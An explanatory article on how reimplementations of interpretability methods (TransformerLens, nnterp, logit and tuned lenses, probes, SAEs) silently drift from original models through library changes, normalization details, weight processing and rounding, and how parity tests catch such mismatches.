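# Reimplementation Drift in Interpretability Methods and How Silent Mismatches Are Caught

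## What is a reimplementation of an interpretability method, and why can it fail unnoticed?

Version 4.54 of *transformers*, the Hugging Face library commonly used to run open language models, changed the format in which Llama and Qwen layers return their results. Experiment code written for the old format often kept running without an error message, and Dumas reported in *nnterp* (2025) that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

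Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Its methods exist as papers and code, and researchers often rewrite that code to suit another model or a faster library, or use someone else's rewrite. A *reimplementation* is new code meant to do what an existing method or model does, whether written from the paper or from the original code. *Drift* is any difference in behaviour between a reimplementation and the original that nobody intended or recorded. Drift that raises no error and yields a plausible result is a *silent mismatch*. The standard of comparison is usually the *reference code*, the implementation that a method's authors released.

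"Reimplementation drift" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Dumas uses the phrases "numerical mismatch" and "silent bugs". Elsewhere in machine learning, "drift" usually means a change over time, such as in the data a model receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the word for changes in a network's features during training in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

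### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Almost all current language models are transformers, which first look up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The largest version of GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors of 1,600 numbers, according to *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, 48 in that model. A layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

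Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total at a token position is the *residual stream*. Barez and colleagues write the step from one layer to the next as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention output has gone in but before the MLP output has. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything that every layer added. The model multiplies this final vector by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. The products are the *logits*, one score for each possible next token, and a last function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities. An *activation* is any vector that the model computes along the way at one layer and token position.

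The equation leaves out *normalization*, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. Before or after each block, and again before the unembedding, a transformer rescales the vector so that its size stays in a fixed range. One common form, RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square of the entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(mean(x²) + ε),

with ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The other, LayerNorm, first subtracts the mean. With gains of 1 and ε ignored, RMSNorm turns the vector (3, 4) into about (0.85, 1.13), and LayerNorm turns it into (−1, 1). The position of the step varies too. Llama and Qwen models normalize what goes into each block, whereas the OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 models normalize what comes out, before adding it to the stream, as Reblitz-Richardson explains in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*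 (2026). Code that gets either detail wrong still produces a vector of the right length.

To see activations, a researcher needs access to the middle of the model's computation. A *hook* is a small function attached to a chosen point in the model. It receives the activation at that point and can store a copy or replace the activation with another vector, which the rest of the model then uses. *nnsight*, a library by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, gives the same access without hand-written hooks. The first example in its documentation sets the output of GPT-2's first layer to zero and saves a later activation as an array of shape 1 × 10 × 768, which holds one text with ten token positions and 768 numbers at each position.

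The same documentation warns that some parts of a model return such an array directly, while others return a tuple, a container that holds the array as its first entry. The change in version 4.54 was from a tuple to the bare array. In Python, the index [0] retrieves the whole array from the tuple, but only the first text in the batch from the bare array. Old code written to edit the activations of 32 prompts would now edit those of only one. The average effect of the edit would then be small, and could be mistaken for a real result.

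### Lenses, probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution

A *lens* turns an intermediate activation into a ranking of output tokens. nostalgebraist's logit lens normalizes a middle layer's activation, multiplies it by W_U, and ranks the tokens by score, which is roughly what the model does with its last layer. In an example from nostalgebraist's post, GPT-2's input breaks off at "GPT-3, an aut". The lens gives "oreceptor" as an early prediction for the continuation and the correct "oregressive" in later layers.

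A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from activations. Probes often use logistic regression, which computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w is a learned vector of weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. High accuracy on new examples means that the property can be recovered from the activation, but it doesn't show that the model uses the property.

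A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild activations with only a few of its many units, called latents, active at once. An encoder computes the latent values from an activation h, typically as f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec. Training penalizes rebuilding error and latent activity. SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 latents, according to *DECODE* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faulty explanations of latents. Researchers try to interpret each latent by looking at the texts that activate it.

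*Attribution* divides a model's output into contributions from either the input tokens or internal components. Attribution to internal components works because the final residual stream vector is a sum, so any logit computed from it is also a sum once the code has handled the final normalization. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest case, direct logit attribution, which measures how much one layer or attention head adds to a given token's score.

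### Where drift enters

An interpretability result depends on a model, the code of a method, and usually something carried over from earlier work. Drift can occur in any of these, and the checks that catch it are different for each.

A reimplementation starts with the copy of the model, because everything else reads from it. TransformerLens, a widely used library, rewrites each architecture from scratch so that every model offers the same named hook points, which Dumas notes may introduce subtle differences from the original. nnsight instead wraps the Hugging Face code, which keeps the original computation but leaves researchers vulnerable to changes in that code, such as those in version 4.54. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026), which presents a new engine for the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, reports a comparison of more than 50 models against other interpretability engines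 and Hugging Face's own code that found "multiple incorrect outputs in other engines". Lin does not give the sizes of these errors, so the report establishes that they exist but little about how much they matter.

The method's code can drift even when the model is reproduced exactly, because prose descriptions leave choices open. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the logit lens as the final layer norm followed by the unembedding, and a layer norm ordinarily includes the learned gains. The original plots by nostalgebraist used activations that were normalized but not rescaled by the learned gains, a detail the post gives in one line addressed to "transformer experts". Two careful programmers working from these different texts could get different rankings. Reference code may not settle such questions, because it can also contain mistakes, as happened with the code for ROME,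 a method for editing facts in language models.

Mismatches can also arise when a researcher reuses a trained probe, a trained SAE or a metric. A probe's weights fit activations produced in the same way as its training activations. If it was trained on activations from after a normalization step, it will still return a probability when given activations from before that step. Metrics carry the same risk because different definitions can share a name. In *stefanhex's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, stefanhex compared SAEs with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, by the share of the variance in the activations that each explains. Two readers, Josh Engels and Adam Karvonen, pointed out errors, mainly a different definition of explained variance. In the corrected version, K-means explains 72 to 87 percent, about as much as basic SAEs and less than better ones, and stefanhex now counts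 the result as evidence neither for nor against SAEs. Both definitions yield plausible percentages, so readers could not have told from the number alone which one the code used.

### Differences that are not drift

Two results can disagree even when all the code is correct, for example when one comes from a deliberate variant of the method. In May 2021, some months after the original post, nostalgebraist added a notebook with an altered decoder that made some models much easier to interpret, and disclosed the change so readers can account for it. If stefanhex had chosen the other definition of explained variance on purpose and stated it, that would also have been a variant. The same line of code can be drift in one project and a variant in another, depending on whether the programmer intended and documented the difference.

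Random seeds are another source of disagreement. SAE training starts from random weights, so two runs of identical code end with somewhat different latents. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the field, classifies this as estimation error, along with variation across datasets and settings. More runs will show how large the variation is, but they will not remove a bug, because it is present in every run.

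A finding may also fail to generalise. A probe that detects some property in film reviews may miss it in legal prose because nothing in its training data separated the property from something that accompanied it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces much of this to several incompatible explanations fitting the same observations equally well and then diverging on new ones. In such cases, the original code would also fail on the new inputs. Drift shows up on the old inputs, so in principle it can be tested by running both implementations on the same model and text, with the same seed where there is one, and checking whether the numbers differ by more than rounding.

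### Why the errors stay silent

A programmer who rewrites a sorting routine can check whether the output is sorted, but interpretability methods rarely allow a comparable check. The true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation directly, as Karvonen, Ong and colleagues point out in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). *DECODE* describes the same problem for SAE latents. There are no known correct explanations to compare against, so researchers use substitute scores, which can disagree about the same explanation. If a reimplemented SAE yields a latent that seems to respond to legal vocabulary, there is no list of the model's real features to check it against.

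Some reimplementations can be checked, because a copied model has an original to match and some methods obey equations that correct code must satisfy. But someone has to run the check, and it has to be strict enough to catch the error. Reblitz-Richardson split what OLMo-3-7B-Instruct writes into its residual stream along one direction, the one associated with refusing requests, into contributions from attention heads, MLPs and the initial embedding. The contributions should have summed to the true value, but they summed to 3.05 times that value. The formula was the usual one for models like Llama, and it omitted the normalization that OLMo applies to each block's output. An automatic test passed the result because it required only that the sum be at least 0.90 times the true value. With the missing step restored, the sum was 0.9999 times the true value, and the share credited to the MLPs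 rose from 0.23 to 0.384. Anyone shown only the 0.23 would have had no reason to doubt it, although the error was visible in the total. This case comes from a single research program, but the same kind of error can go unnoticed in others.

Checking array shapes catches many programming errors but gives little protection here. The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so code that reads layer 11 instead of layer 12 still receives an array of the expected size. A lens multiplies that array by W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, so even a wrong vector of the right length produces a top token. Nonsense output isn't a reliable sign of an error either, since nostalgebraist found "weird nonsense like 'Garland'" in the early layers of GPT-2 when the method was working as intended. A researcher may therefore attribute gibberish at layer 3 to the layer itself, or stop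 checking after seeing a sensible word at layer 20.

The training loss of a probe or SAE, the measure of error that training reduces, can fall even when the code is wrong, so the usual check on training can miss mistakes. The optimizer reduces whatever quantity the code computes, on whatever data the code supplies. An SAE mistakenly given activations from the wrong layer learns to reconstruct those, and its loss curve may look normal. With an error in the training procedure, the loss can also fall, but less than it should. The bug in ghost gradients, a technique for reviving latents that have stopped activating, was an error of this kind.

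Interpretability methods can produce convincing results even from networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper passes 300 film-review sentences through a language model with random weights, and a simple probe still predicts the reviews' sentiment with better than trivial accuracy. It cites similar results for attribution maps and SAEs. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) likewise found that a method for inferring word properties scored highly even on random or corrupted features, and that only deliberate controls exposed the problem. These aren't cases of drift, since the code worked as intended. But if correct code can produce a convincing result from a network that has learned nothing, a convincing result is weak evidence that the code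 is correct.

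## Is the model under study the same as the original model?

Before April 2026, researchers who loaded Llama 3.1 through TransformerLens ran Meta's trained weights in the library's own code instead of the code Hugging Face distributes for them. TransformerLens copied the weights into a single class, HookedTransformer, that had to support every architecture. Its outputs matched those of the Hugging Face code to within rounding unless the class contained a mistake, in which case researchers were studying a slightly different model without knowing it.

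### One common form for every architecture

After leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, Neel Nanda created TransformerLens because he was frustrated with open-source tools that made models easy to run but hard to inspect. Its HookedTransformer class uses the same names for corresponding parts of different models, so a script written for GPT-2 can also run on Llama. To add an architecture, a contributor writes code that renames and reshapes the published weights, and a configuration that records details such as the number of attention heads and how the model encodes position. The code often still runs when a number in the configuration is wrong. The maintainers of TransformerLens now describe any divergence from Hugging Face's version of a model as "a latent source of bugs".

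Only one of the early corrections has a reported size. In version 1.11.0, contributors cut the errors in Llama 2's logits from about 1 to about 0.0001, according to a copy of the release notes on *Transformer-lens*, a page by the software-security company Safety. An error of 1 in the gap between two logits changes the odds between the two tokens by a factor of 2.7, which is enough to change many top predictions.

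When the maintainers released version 2.2.0, they announced better accuracy "across the board" and advised everyone to update immediately. The changes listed in Safety's copy of the release notes include matching Hugging Face's GPT-2 and MLP code exactly, and restoring an output bias that the attention code had left out when a model ran in 4-bit precision. The notes don't give the sizes of these errors, so someone rereading an older GPT-2 study can't tell from them whether the differences were large enough to matter.

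The correction to Llama 3.1 shows how a quick test can miss an error. Llama models encode position by rotation. Before an attention head compares a query vector at one position with a key vector at another, the code splits each vector into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the vector's position. Pair i turns by base^(−2i/d) radians per token, where d is the width of the head and the base is a constant fixed in training. TransformerLens' *Releases* records that version 2.8.0 added configurations for Llama 3.1 and version 2.8.1 set the correct base.

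Suppose the code uses a base of 10,000 for a model trained with 500,000, and d is 128. Pair 32 then turns by 0.01 radians per token instead of 0.0014. Between tokens ten positions apart, the angle is off by less than 0.09 radians, about five degrees. Between tokens 500 positions apart, the angle is 5 radians instead of 0.7. So the output on a short factual prompt could look fine even though long-range attention was badly wrong.

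This error has no effect on a single-token input, because the token can attend only to itself and its attention weight is 1 whatever the rotation. The same is true of a wrong attention scale, the constant that multiplies the attention scores. The TransformerLens maintainers corrected this scale for Gemma 2 in version 2.3.1. The project's debugging guide, *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, recommends starting with a single token and then moving on to longer inputs. Its short script for quick comparisons uses only one token, so it can't detect an error in either setting.

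Some corrections concerned the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token that many models expect before the text. HookedTransformer adds one by default, even for models trained without it, because attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting state, according to a code comment reproduced in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026). According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, the maintainers turned this default off for Bloom in version 2.9.0, changed Bloom's configuration again in 2.10.0, and turned the default off for Qwen in 2.11.0. An extra token moves every word one position along, so code that reads position 5 gets a different word, and every attention head has one more position to attend to.

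The old default was deliberate and documented, so it is a variant by the earlier definition. It became drift when someone who didn't know about the extra token compared the results with those from Hugging Face's own tokenizer. A parity test can easily miss this, because such tests often feed the same token numbers to both models and skip the tokenizer. The tokenizer's configuration file isn't always reliable either. TransformerLens' *Contributing* guide gives the example of Cohere's models, which are configured as adding no BOS token although the tokenizer adds one. The guide recommends running the tokenizer on "hello" and checking the first number.

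A modified model can also lose its modification when it is loaded. One researcher fine-tuned GPT-2 to work without LayerNorm, and a reader posted code for loading the model into TransformerLens in a comment under *you can remove gpt2 s layernorm by fine tuning for an hour*. The reader had to reset ε, the small constant in LayerNorm's formula, manually because TransformerLens overwrites it. Anyone who omitted that step could have studied a model that still applied normalization.

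### Same outputs, different activations

Even when HookedTransformer's code is correct, its weights differ from the original model's by design. By default, it applies *weight processing*, which changes the weights to make the activations easier to analyse without changing the model's predictions.

The first step is to fold the norm. LayerNorm centres and rescales a vector x to give x̂, then multiplies by learned gains w and adds a learned bias b. A linear layer with weights W and bias B usually comes next. Since both operations are linear, TransformerLens' *further comments* combines them:

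(w ⊙ x̂ + b)W + B = x̂(diag(w)W) + (bW + B),

where diag(w) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal. The code stores diag(w)W and bW + B as the new weights and bias, and the norm only has to centre and rescale. Take x̂ = (1, −1), gains (2, 1), no biases, and a linear layer that computes 3 times the first entry plus the second. The original model passes on (2, −1) and gets 5. The folded model passes on (1, −1) to a layer with weights (6, 1) and also gets 5. A hook on the norm's output, however, now returns (1, −1) and not (2, −1).

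The next step, centring the writing weights, changes the residual stream itself. In a LayerNorm model, every component that reads the stream first subtracts the vector's mean, so the mean has no effect. The code therefore subtracts the mean from whatever the embeddings, attention heads and MLPs write. The benefit is debatable, and *further comments* says "I have no idea!" about why removing the mean is useful. A later TransformerLens page, *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, recommends centring for anyone who studies the length of residual stream vectors.

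Centring an activation can reverse a probe's prediction. Take the activation (3, 1, 0, 0) and a probe with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and bias −2.5. The score on the raw activation is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.62, so the probe predicts that the property is present. Centring subtracts the activation's mean, 1, which gives (2, 0, −1, −1). The score is then 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the probability is 0.38, so the probe predicts that the property is absent.

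With gains of 1 and ε ignored, LayerNorm turns both vectors into (1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82), so everything after it receives identical input and the logits are unchanged. Two models can therefore produce the same logits on every prompt while a probe gives opposite answers on their activations.

In general, centring lowers a probe's score by the activation's mean times the sum of the probe's weights. The score doesn't change if the weights sum to zero, and changes little if they nearly do. Training a new probe on centred activations also avoids the problem, because the bias can adapt. The risk comes from training a probe, an SAE or a lens such as the tuned lens on one version of the model and then using it on the other.

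All this applies only to LayerNorm. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so it turns (3, 1, 0, 0) into about (1.90, 0.63, 0, 0), which is quite different from its output for the centred vector. Centring the writing weights of a Llama model, which uses RMSNorm, would therefore change its predictions. The TransformerLens reference page for these functions, *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, directs users to fold only the gains of an RMSNorm and to turn off the centring that normally goes with folding.

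Two further steps are on by default. Centring the unembedding subtracts the mean logit, so logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2. The probabilities stay the same because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. The attention weights in each head sum to 1, so the head's value bias always adds the same vector to the layer's output. Folding the value biases moves that vector into a bias shared by the whole layer, which changes the contribution credited to each head but not the layer's total output.

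| Step, in a LayerNorm model | What changes inside | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold the norm | Output of each norm | Same | Same |
| Centre the writing weights | Residual stream | Same | Same |
| Centre the unembedding | Nothing before the logits | Shifted by a constant at each position | Same |
| Fold the value biases | Values and outputs of individual heads | Same | Same |

"Same" here means equal up to rounding. A test that compares probabilities will pass after all four steps. The third step changes the raw logits, so a test that compares those will fail even though nothing is wrong.

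Processed weights are the right choice for some work. Attribution code written for HookedTransformer can leave out the norm's gains because the weights already contain them. On raw weights, the same code omits the gains from the calculation, and TransformerLens warns that the resulting attributions are wrong.

### Wrapping the original code

*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced TransformerBridge, a replacement for HookedTransformer, on 17 April 2026. TransformerBridge runs Hugging Face's own model inside an adapter that maps the model's parts to TransformerLens's standard names and attaches the hooks. At release it supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families at the time of version 2.0. Larson, the primary maintainer, says HookedTransformer was replaced because rewriting each new architecture took a great deal of work and each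 rewrite could diverge from the original.

The release also changed a default. TransformerBridge leaves the weights raw unless the user calls enable_compatibility_mode. TransformerLens documents that this function also makes the old hook names available, and that its no_processing option does so without changing the weights. A script that requests "blocks.5.hook_resid_pre" therefore gets a centred residual stream from HookedTransformer's GPT-2 by default, but a centred or raw one from TransformerBridge's GPT-2, depending on that option. A probe trained on HookedTransformer's GPT-2 in 2024 and reused on the raw stream after the upgrade would have the same mismatch as the worked example, in reverse. The migration guide explains the change clearly, but the probe's output would not alert someone who hadn't read it. Unless no_processing is on, the function also changes the weights permanently,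 so a notebook that calls it halfway through will mix raw and processed activations unless the researcher reloads the model.

nnterp, the library that Dumas presented in 2025, takes the wrapping approach too. It builds on nnsight and gives the parts of more than 50 model variants common names, with functions that always return a layer's activation in the same format. Each time a model loads, nnterp runs four checks:

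1. The outputs of the model's parts have the expected shapes.
2. Attention probabilities sum to 1.
3. An intervention on an activation changes the model's output.
4. Skipping layers preserves causality, meaning the order in which one part of the computation can affect another.

These checks are quick and run automatically, so nobody has to remember them. They test whether the hooks connect to working parts of the model, but they can't establish that each hook has the right label. If two layers had swapped names, the shapes would be correct and interventions on either would still have an effect. Dumas calls them sanity checks and warns that subtle errors in identifying a model's parts may get through.

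Rewriting the model gives a researcher control. Every intermediate value has a hook, the code is the same for all models, and updates to Hugging Face's layers don't change it. Wrapping the original code exposes only the values that code computes. Fast attention routines, for example, never produce the table of attention probabilities that many studies need, so nnterp must use a slower routine to get it. Even then, nnterp finds the probabilities by the name of a variable in Hugging Face's code, so renaming that variable could break nnterp.

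Rewriting a model can introduce errors like those corrected above, and keeping them few takes work. The old system, HookedTransformer, has been in maintenance mode since version 3.0, and its full-model tests are switched off because of a technical problem. Contributors' changes to it are therefore "essentially untested at the acceptance level", according to TransformerLens. This matters to anyone who stays on HookedTransformer for stability.

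Wrapping removes much of the risk in the forward pass but not all of it, because an adapter also contains settings and some computation. The most common adapter bugs in the debugging guide include a wrong rotary base and a missing embedding scale, which are much like the mistakes people made when rewriting models. Larson also plans to have Claude draft adapters. TransformerLens checks each adapter against the Hugging Face model. The forward pass must score 100 percent. Weight processing must score at least 75 percent and pass two required tests, and a poor score for generated text never causes a failure. According to the contributor guide, an adapter can pass with a real bug. For example, the original model may apply a scaling factor while running that the adapter's author forgot to build into the weights before processing.

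The same hook name can also refer to different activations in different models. In compatibility mode, the hook for the input to attention reads the residual stream before the norm in most models. OLMo 2 normalizes each block's output instead, and according to the TransformerLens documentation, the hook there reads the stream after attention has added its output. The values come from the original code and are correct, but a study that compares "attention inputs" across Llama and OLMo 2 would be comparing activations from different points in the computation.

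Wrapped code also changes whenever the original does, so describing it as "identical to the Hugging Face model" is complete only with a version number. In version 5.10.1 of transformers, Hugging Face fixed an overflow in the image-processing part of Gemma 4. Some numbers had been too large for a 16-bit format, and the fix may slightly change the outputs of models running in that format, according to Hugging Face's *Release v5.10.1*. A wrapper would have reproduced the overflow before the update and the corrected values after it. The library had reached version 5.22.2 by 6 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026).

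Wrapping still looks like the better default for most new work. It needs less new code per model, and the maintainers of the best-known library of rewritten models have abandoned rewriting as their main approach. A rewritten model is still usable if someone has compared it with the original, layer by layer and on long inputs. Wrapping has its own risk, since the results may not be reproducible a year later if nobody recorded the library version.

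### How a change from tuples to tensors went unnoticed

Version 4.54 of transformers shows the risk of depending on someone else's code. Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0* describes the release as a response to complaints that the library was bloated and slow, with the code for standard Llama models cut to 500 lines. This version also switched from tuples to bare tensors, PyTorch's term for arrays.

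Old code that takes entry [0] of a layer's output now gets only the first text in the batch. Whether the code then crashes depends on the rest of the line. If it goes on to request all texts, the last token and all features, it indexes three dimensions of an array that now has two, and Python reports an error that exposes the problem.

A line that averages over the first dimension still runs. It used to average over the texts in the batch and give one vector per token position, but now it averages over the positions of the first text and gives a single vector. PyTorch stretches a single vector to fit a larger array when adding or subtracting them, so later lines may run too. If the researcher wanted to subtract a separate baseline from each position, the code now subtracts the same one from all of them.

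A batch of one prompt often hides the problem. Code that edits only the first prompt's activations in place still changes the right numbers, because the batch contains no other prompts. A researcher might check the edit on one example, see the expected change in the model's answer, and then run the full experiment in larger batches, where most prompts go unedited.

nnterp caught the change on the day of the release, according to Dumas, through the checks it runs at loading. Its access functions also remove the cause, since layers_output[5] returns a tensor whichever format the underlying layer uses. Dumas does not count the affected experiments or name any, so how many published results the change altered is unknown. Researchers can protect their own code with a line that stops the program unless the activation has as many texts as the batch, provided that they test it with at least two.

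### Rounding that looks like a bug

Two correct implementations rarely give identical numbers, because computers round after almost every operation. Float32 keeps about seven significant digits, while bfloat16, which uses half the memory, keeps between two and three. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, and 0.125 apart between 16 and 32, where logits often fall.

Because of rounding, the order of additions can change the result. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again, and adding another 1 still gives 256. If the code adds the two 1s first, it gets 258. A model performs billions of such additions, and two programs seldom perform them in the same order, even when their mathematics is equivalent. This may explain the greatly improved accuracy that TransformerLens' maintainers announced for version 2.10. Nine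 of the 17 changes listed in its notes replace einsum, a function that multiplies and sums arrays according to a compact formula. The replacements should be mathematically equivalent, so the most likely gain is an order of operations closer to Hugging Face's.

Batching can change results for the same reason. To process texts of different lengths together, code pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens. A fast attention routine may then divide the longer array into different blocks and add them up in a different order. Bergson is a library that computes how individual examples affect a model. Its *Numerical Stability* reports that some models give inconsistent gradients for the same example when it's part of a batch, and attributes this to the optimized attention routines. It also supplies a test that separates the effect of padding from that of batching alone.

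The remedy is slower. In Bergson's benchmark on 500 documents, OLMo-2-1B took 45.5 seconds in bfloat16 and 141.2 seconds in float32 with the slower attention routine. Not all models need it, and the evidence concerns gradients, which may be more sensitive than activations. Padding can also cause a real bug if the code numbers positions wrongly or lets real tokens attend to padding tokens. This bug may at first look like the harmless effect of padding.

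Different engines running the same model add their own rounding errors. In *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a thread on the forum of the text-generation engine vLLM, a user compared the probabilities that vLLM and Hugging Face assigned to the same tokens. One token had a probability of 0.512 in vLLM and 0.548 in Hugging Face. The relative error in the log probabilities averaged 5 percent and reached 38 percent, though in float32 it was below 1 percent. This is one user's measurement, and they were unsure of the cause, but it suggests that generating text with one engine and analysing it with another can introduce a mismatch.

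A rounding error that would usually stay small in an ordinary layer can become large in a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of these models contains several MLPs, called experts, and a small router that scores them and sends each token only to the few with the highest scores. Suppose the lowest-scoring expert selected has a score of 1.500, and the next expert has 1.499. A rounding error of 0.002 can reverse their order, which sends the token through a different expert with different weights.

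For Mixtral, a model of this type, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in half precision (16-bit numbers), the absolute error in the logits compared with the original model had a standard deviation of about 0.002. This small figure doesn't rule out rare large errors, since it would be the same if one logit in a thousand were off by 0.063 and the rest were exact. A more informative comparison would separately report the errors for tokens where both versions chose the same experts. To reduce the errors, TransformerLens recommends using higher precision and skipping weight processing, because the processing rounds the weights again.

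### Setting a tolerance

The *tolerance* of a parity test is the largest difference that the test accepts as rounding error. Correct code fails if the tolerance is too strict, and bugs get through if it's too loose. No single value suits every number format.

The best first check compares the two models with as little rounding as possible. The TransformerLens maintainers recommend using float32, the plain attention routine and unprocessed weights, with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) disabled in both models. Under these settings, the largest difference between a TransformerBridge model and the Hugging Face original is typically below 0.00005, and the maintainers treat 0.0001 or more as suspicious. With PyTorch's faster attention routine, differences of up to 0.0005 are normal. These figures come from experience with one library, so they are only a starting point for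 other libraries.

When a difference falls in the doubtful range, the guide recommends repeating the comparison in float64, which keeps about 16 digits. Rounding errors should shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, whereas a difference caused by a bug stays the same size. If a difference of 0.0003 falls to about 10⁻¹², it was rounding error. If it's still 0.0003, the cause is something else, such as a wrong ε. The test needs float64 throughout, because if one side converts to float32 for a single step, the difference will shrink by less and someone could mistake the remainder for a bug.

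Most experiments run in bfloat16, for which TransformerLens gives 0.01 as the normal limit. That doesn't work as a fixed tolerance for logits stored in bfloat16, because neighbouring numbers above 2 are at least 0.016 apart and the test would accept only identical values. It's safer to measure the rounding directly by running the original model on the same texts twice, once individually and once in padded batches. If the two runs' log probabilities differ by up to 0.03, a tolerance of 0.05 for the reimplementation is reasonable, provided that the float32 comparison has passed and padding isn't causing a bug. An effect of 0.02 on a single prompt is then too small to interpret in bfloat16, whichever implementation produced it.

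The same procedure works for activations, and a study of activations needs it because matching logits don't guarantee matching activations. The researcher compares the residual stream after each layer, using raw weights in both models. The vectors often grow from layer to layer, so it makes sense to divide each difference by the length of the original model's vector. Rounding error usually accumulates gradually across layers, so a sudden jump in the difference at one layer is a good reason to inspect that layer's code.

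## What goes wrong when a lens is rebuilt?

Two copies of a model can have identical activations and still give different lens readouts, because the lens code applies its own steps to the activations before the unembedding matrix W_U.

### Three formulas

With h_ℓ again the residual stream after layer ℓ, and norm the model's own final normalization, the logit lens is

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W_U · norm(h_ℓ).

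*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as a truncation. The model's true logits are W_U · norm(h_ℓ + everything the later layers add), and the lens replaces those additions with zero. This works reasonably well for GPT-2 but badly for BLOOM and OPT-125M, where the lens's top token in more than half the layers is often the input token.

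The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A tuned lens therefore estimates the model's final output from an earlier layer.

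The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from Anthropic. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It also multiplies the activation by a matrix, but nobody trains that matrix to predict anything. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, in which row i, column j gives the change in output number i per small change in input number j. The J-lens uses the average Jacobian from layer ℓ to the end of the model:

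J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],  JLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ).

Here t is the position of the activation, t′ is the same position or a later one, and E is an average over positions and prompts. Because t′ can be later, the J-lens ranks words that the activation makes the model more likely to output at t or later.

The tuned lens becomes the logit lens when A_ℓ is the identity matrix and b_ℓ is zero, and the J-lens does when J_ℓ is the identity. All three lenses therefore share norm and W_U, and an error in implementing either one can distort all three in the same way. Comparing the lenses won't necessarily reveal the error.

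In 2021, nostalgebraist added an altered decoder that keeps the model's last layer. Belrose and colleagues write it as W_U · norm(h_ℓ + F_L(h_ℓ)), where F_L(h_ℓ) is what the last layer adds to h_ℓ. They also kept the last layer in their tuned lens for GPT-Neo, but left it out for GPT-2 and Pythia. Someone who loads the GPT-Neo corrections into code without the last layer gets a different lens from the one that was trained.

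An error in the layer number can also be hard to notice with a tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues found that corrections trained for one layer usually work on nearby layers with only a modest loss of accuracy. They also moved a lens from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it, and the KL divergence rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte. This makes tuned lenses convenient to reuse, but it also means that a lens from the wrong layer or checkpoint may look only slightly worse than the right one.

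### One norm too many, or too few

The plots in *interpreting GPT* omit the final LayerNorm's gains and biases. Belrose and colleagues instead apply the complete LayerNorm, as does Kongmanee (2025) in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*.

A difference in gains alone can change which token scores highest. In the earlier example, RMSNorm with gains of 1 turned (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). If the first entry is token A's score and the second is token B's, B scores higher. With gains of 2 and 1, the vector becomes (1.70, 1.13), and A scores higher.

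The J-lens experiment described later in this section measured the bias's effect in GPT-2 small. In the logit lens at layer 0, the median rank of the token the model went on to predict was 43 with the final bias term and 910 without it. GPT-2's unembedding has no bias, so the term must come from the final LayerNorm. Its effect on each token's score correlated at 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Much of the logit lens's apparent accuracy at layer 0 therefore came from a constant push towards common tokens. A rebuild would include this push if it followed the later formula, but not if it followed the 2020 plots.

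Gemma models store each gain as its difference from 1, which can cause another error. A stored value of 0.1 means a gain of 1.1, so code that multiplies by the stored value makes that entry less than a tenth of its correct size.

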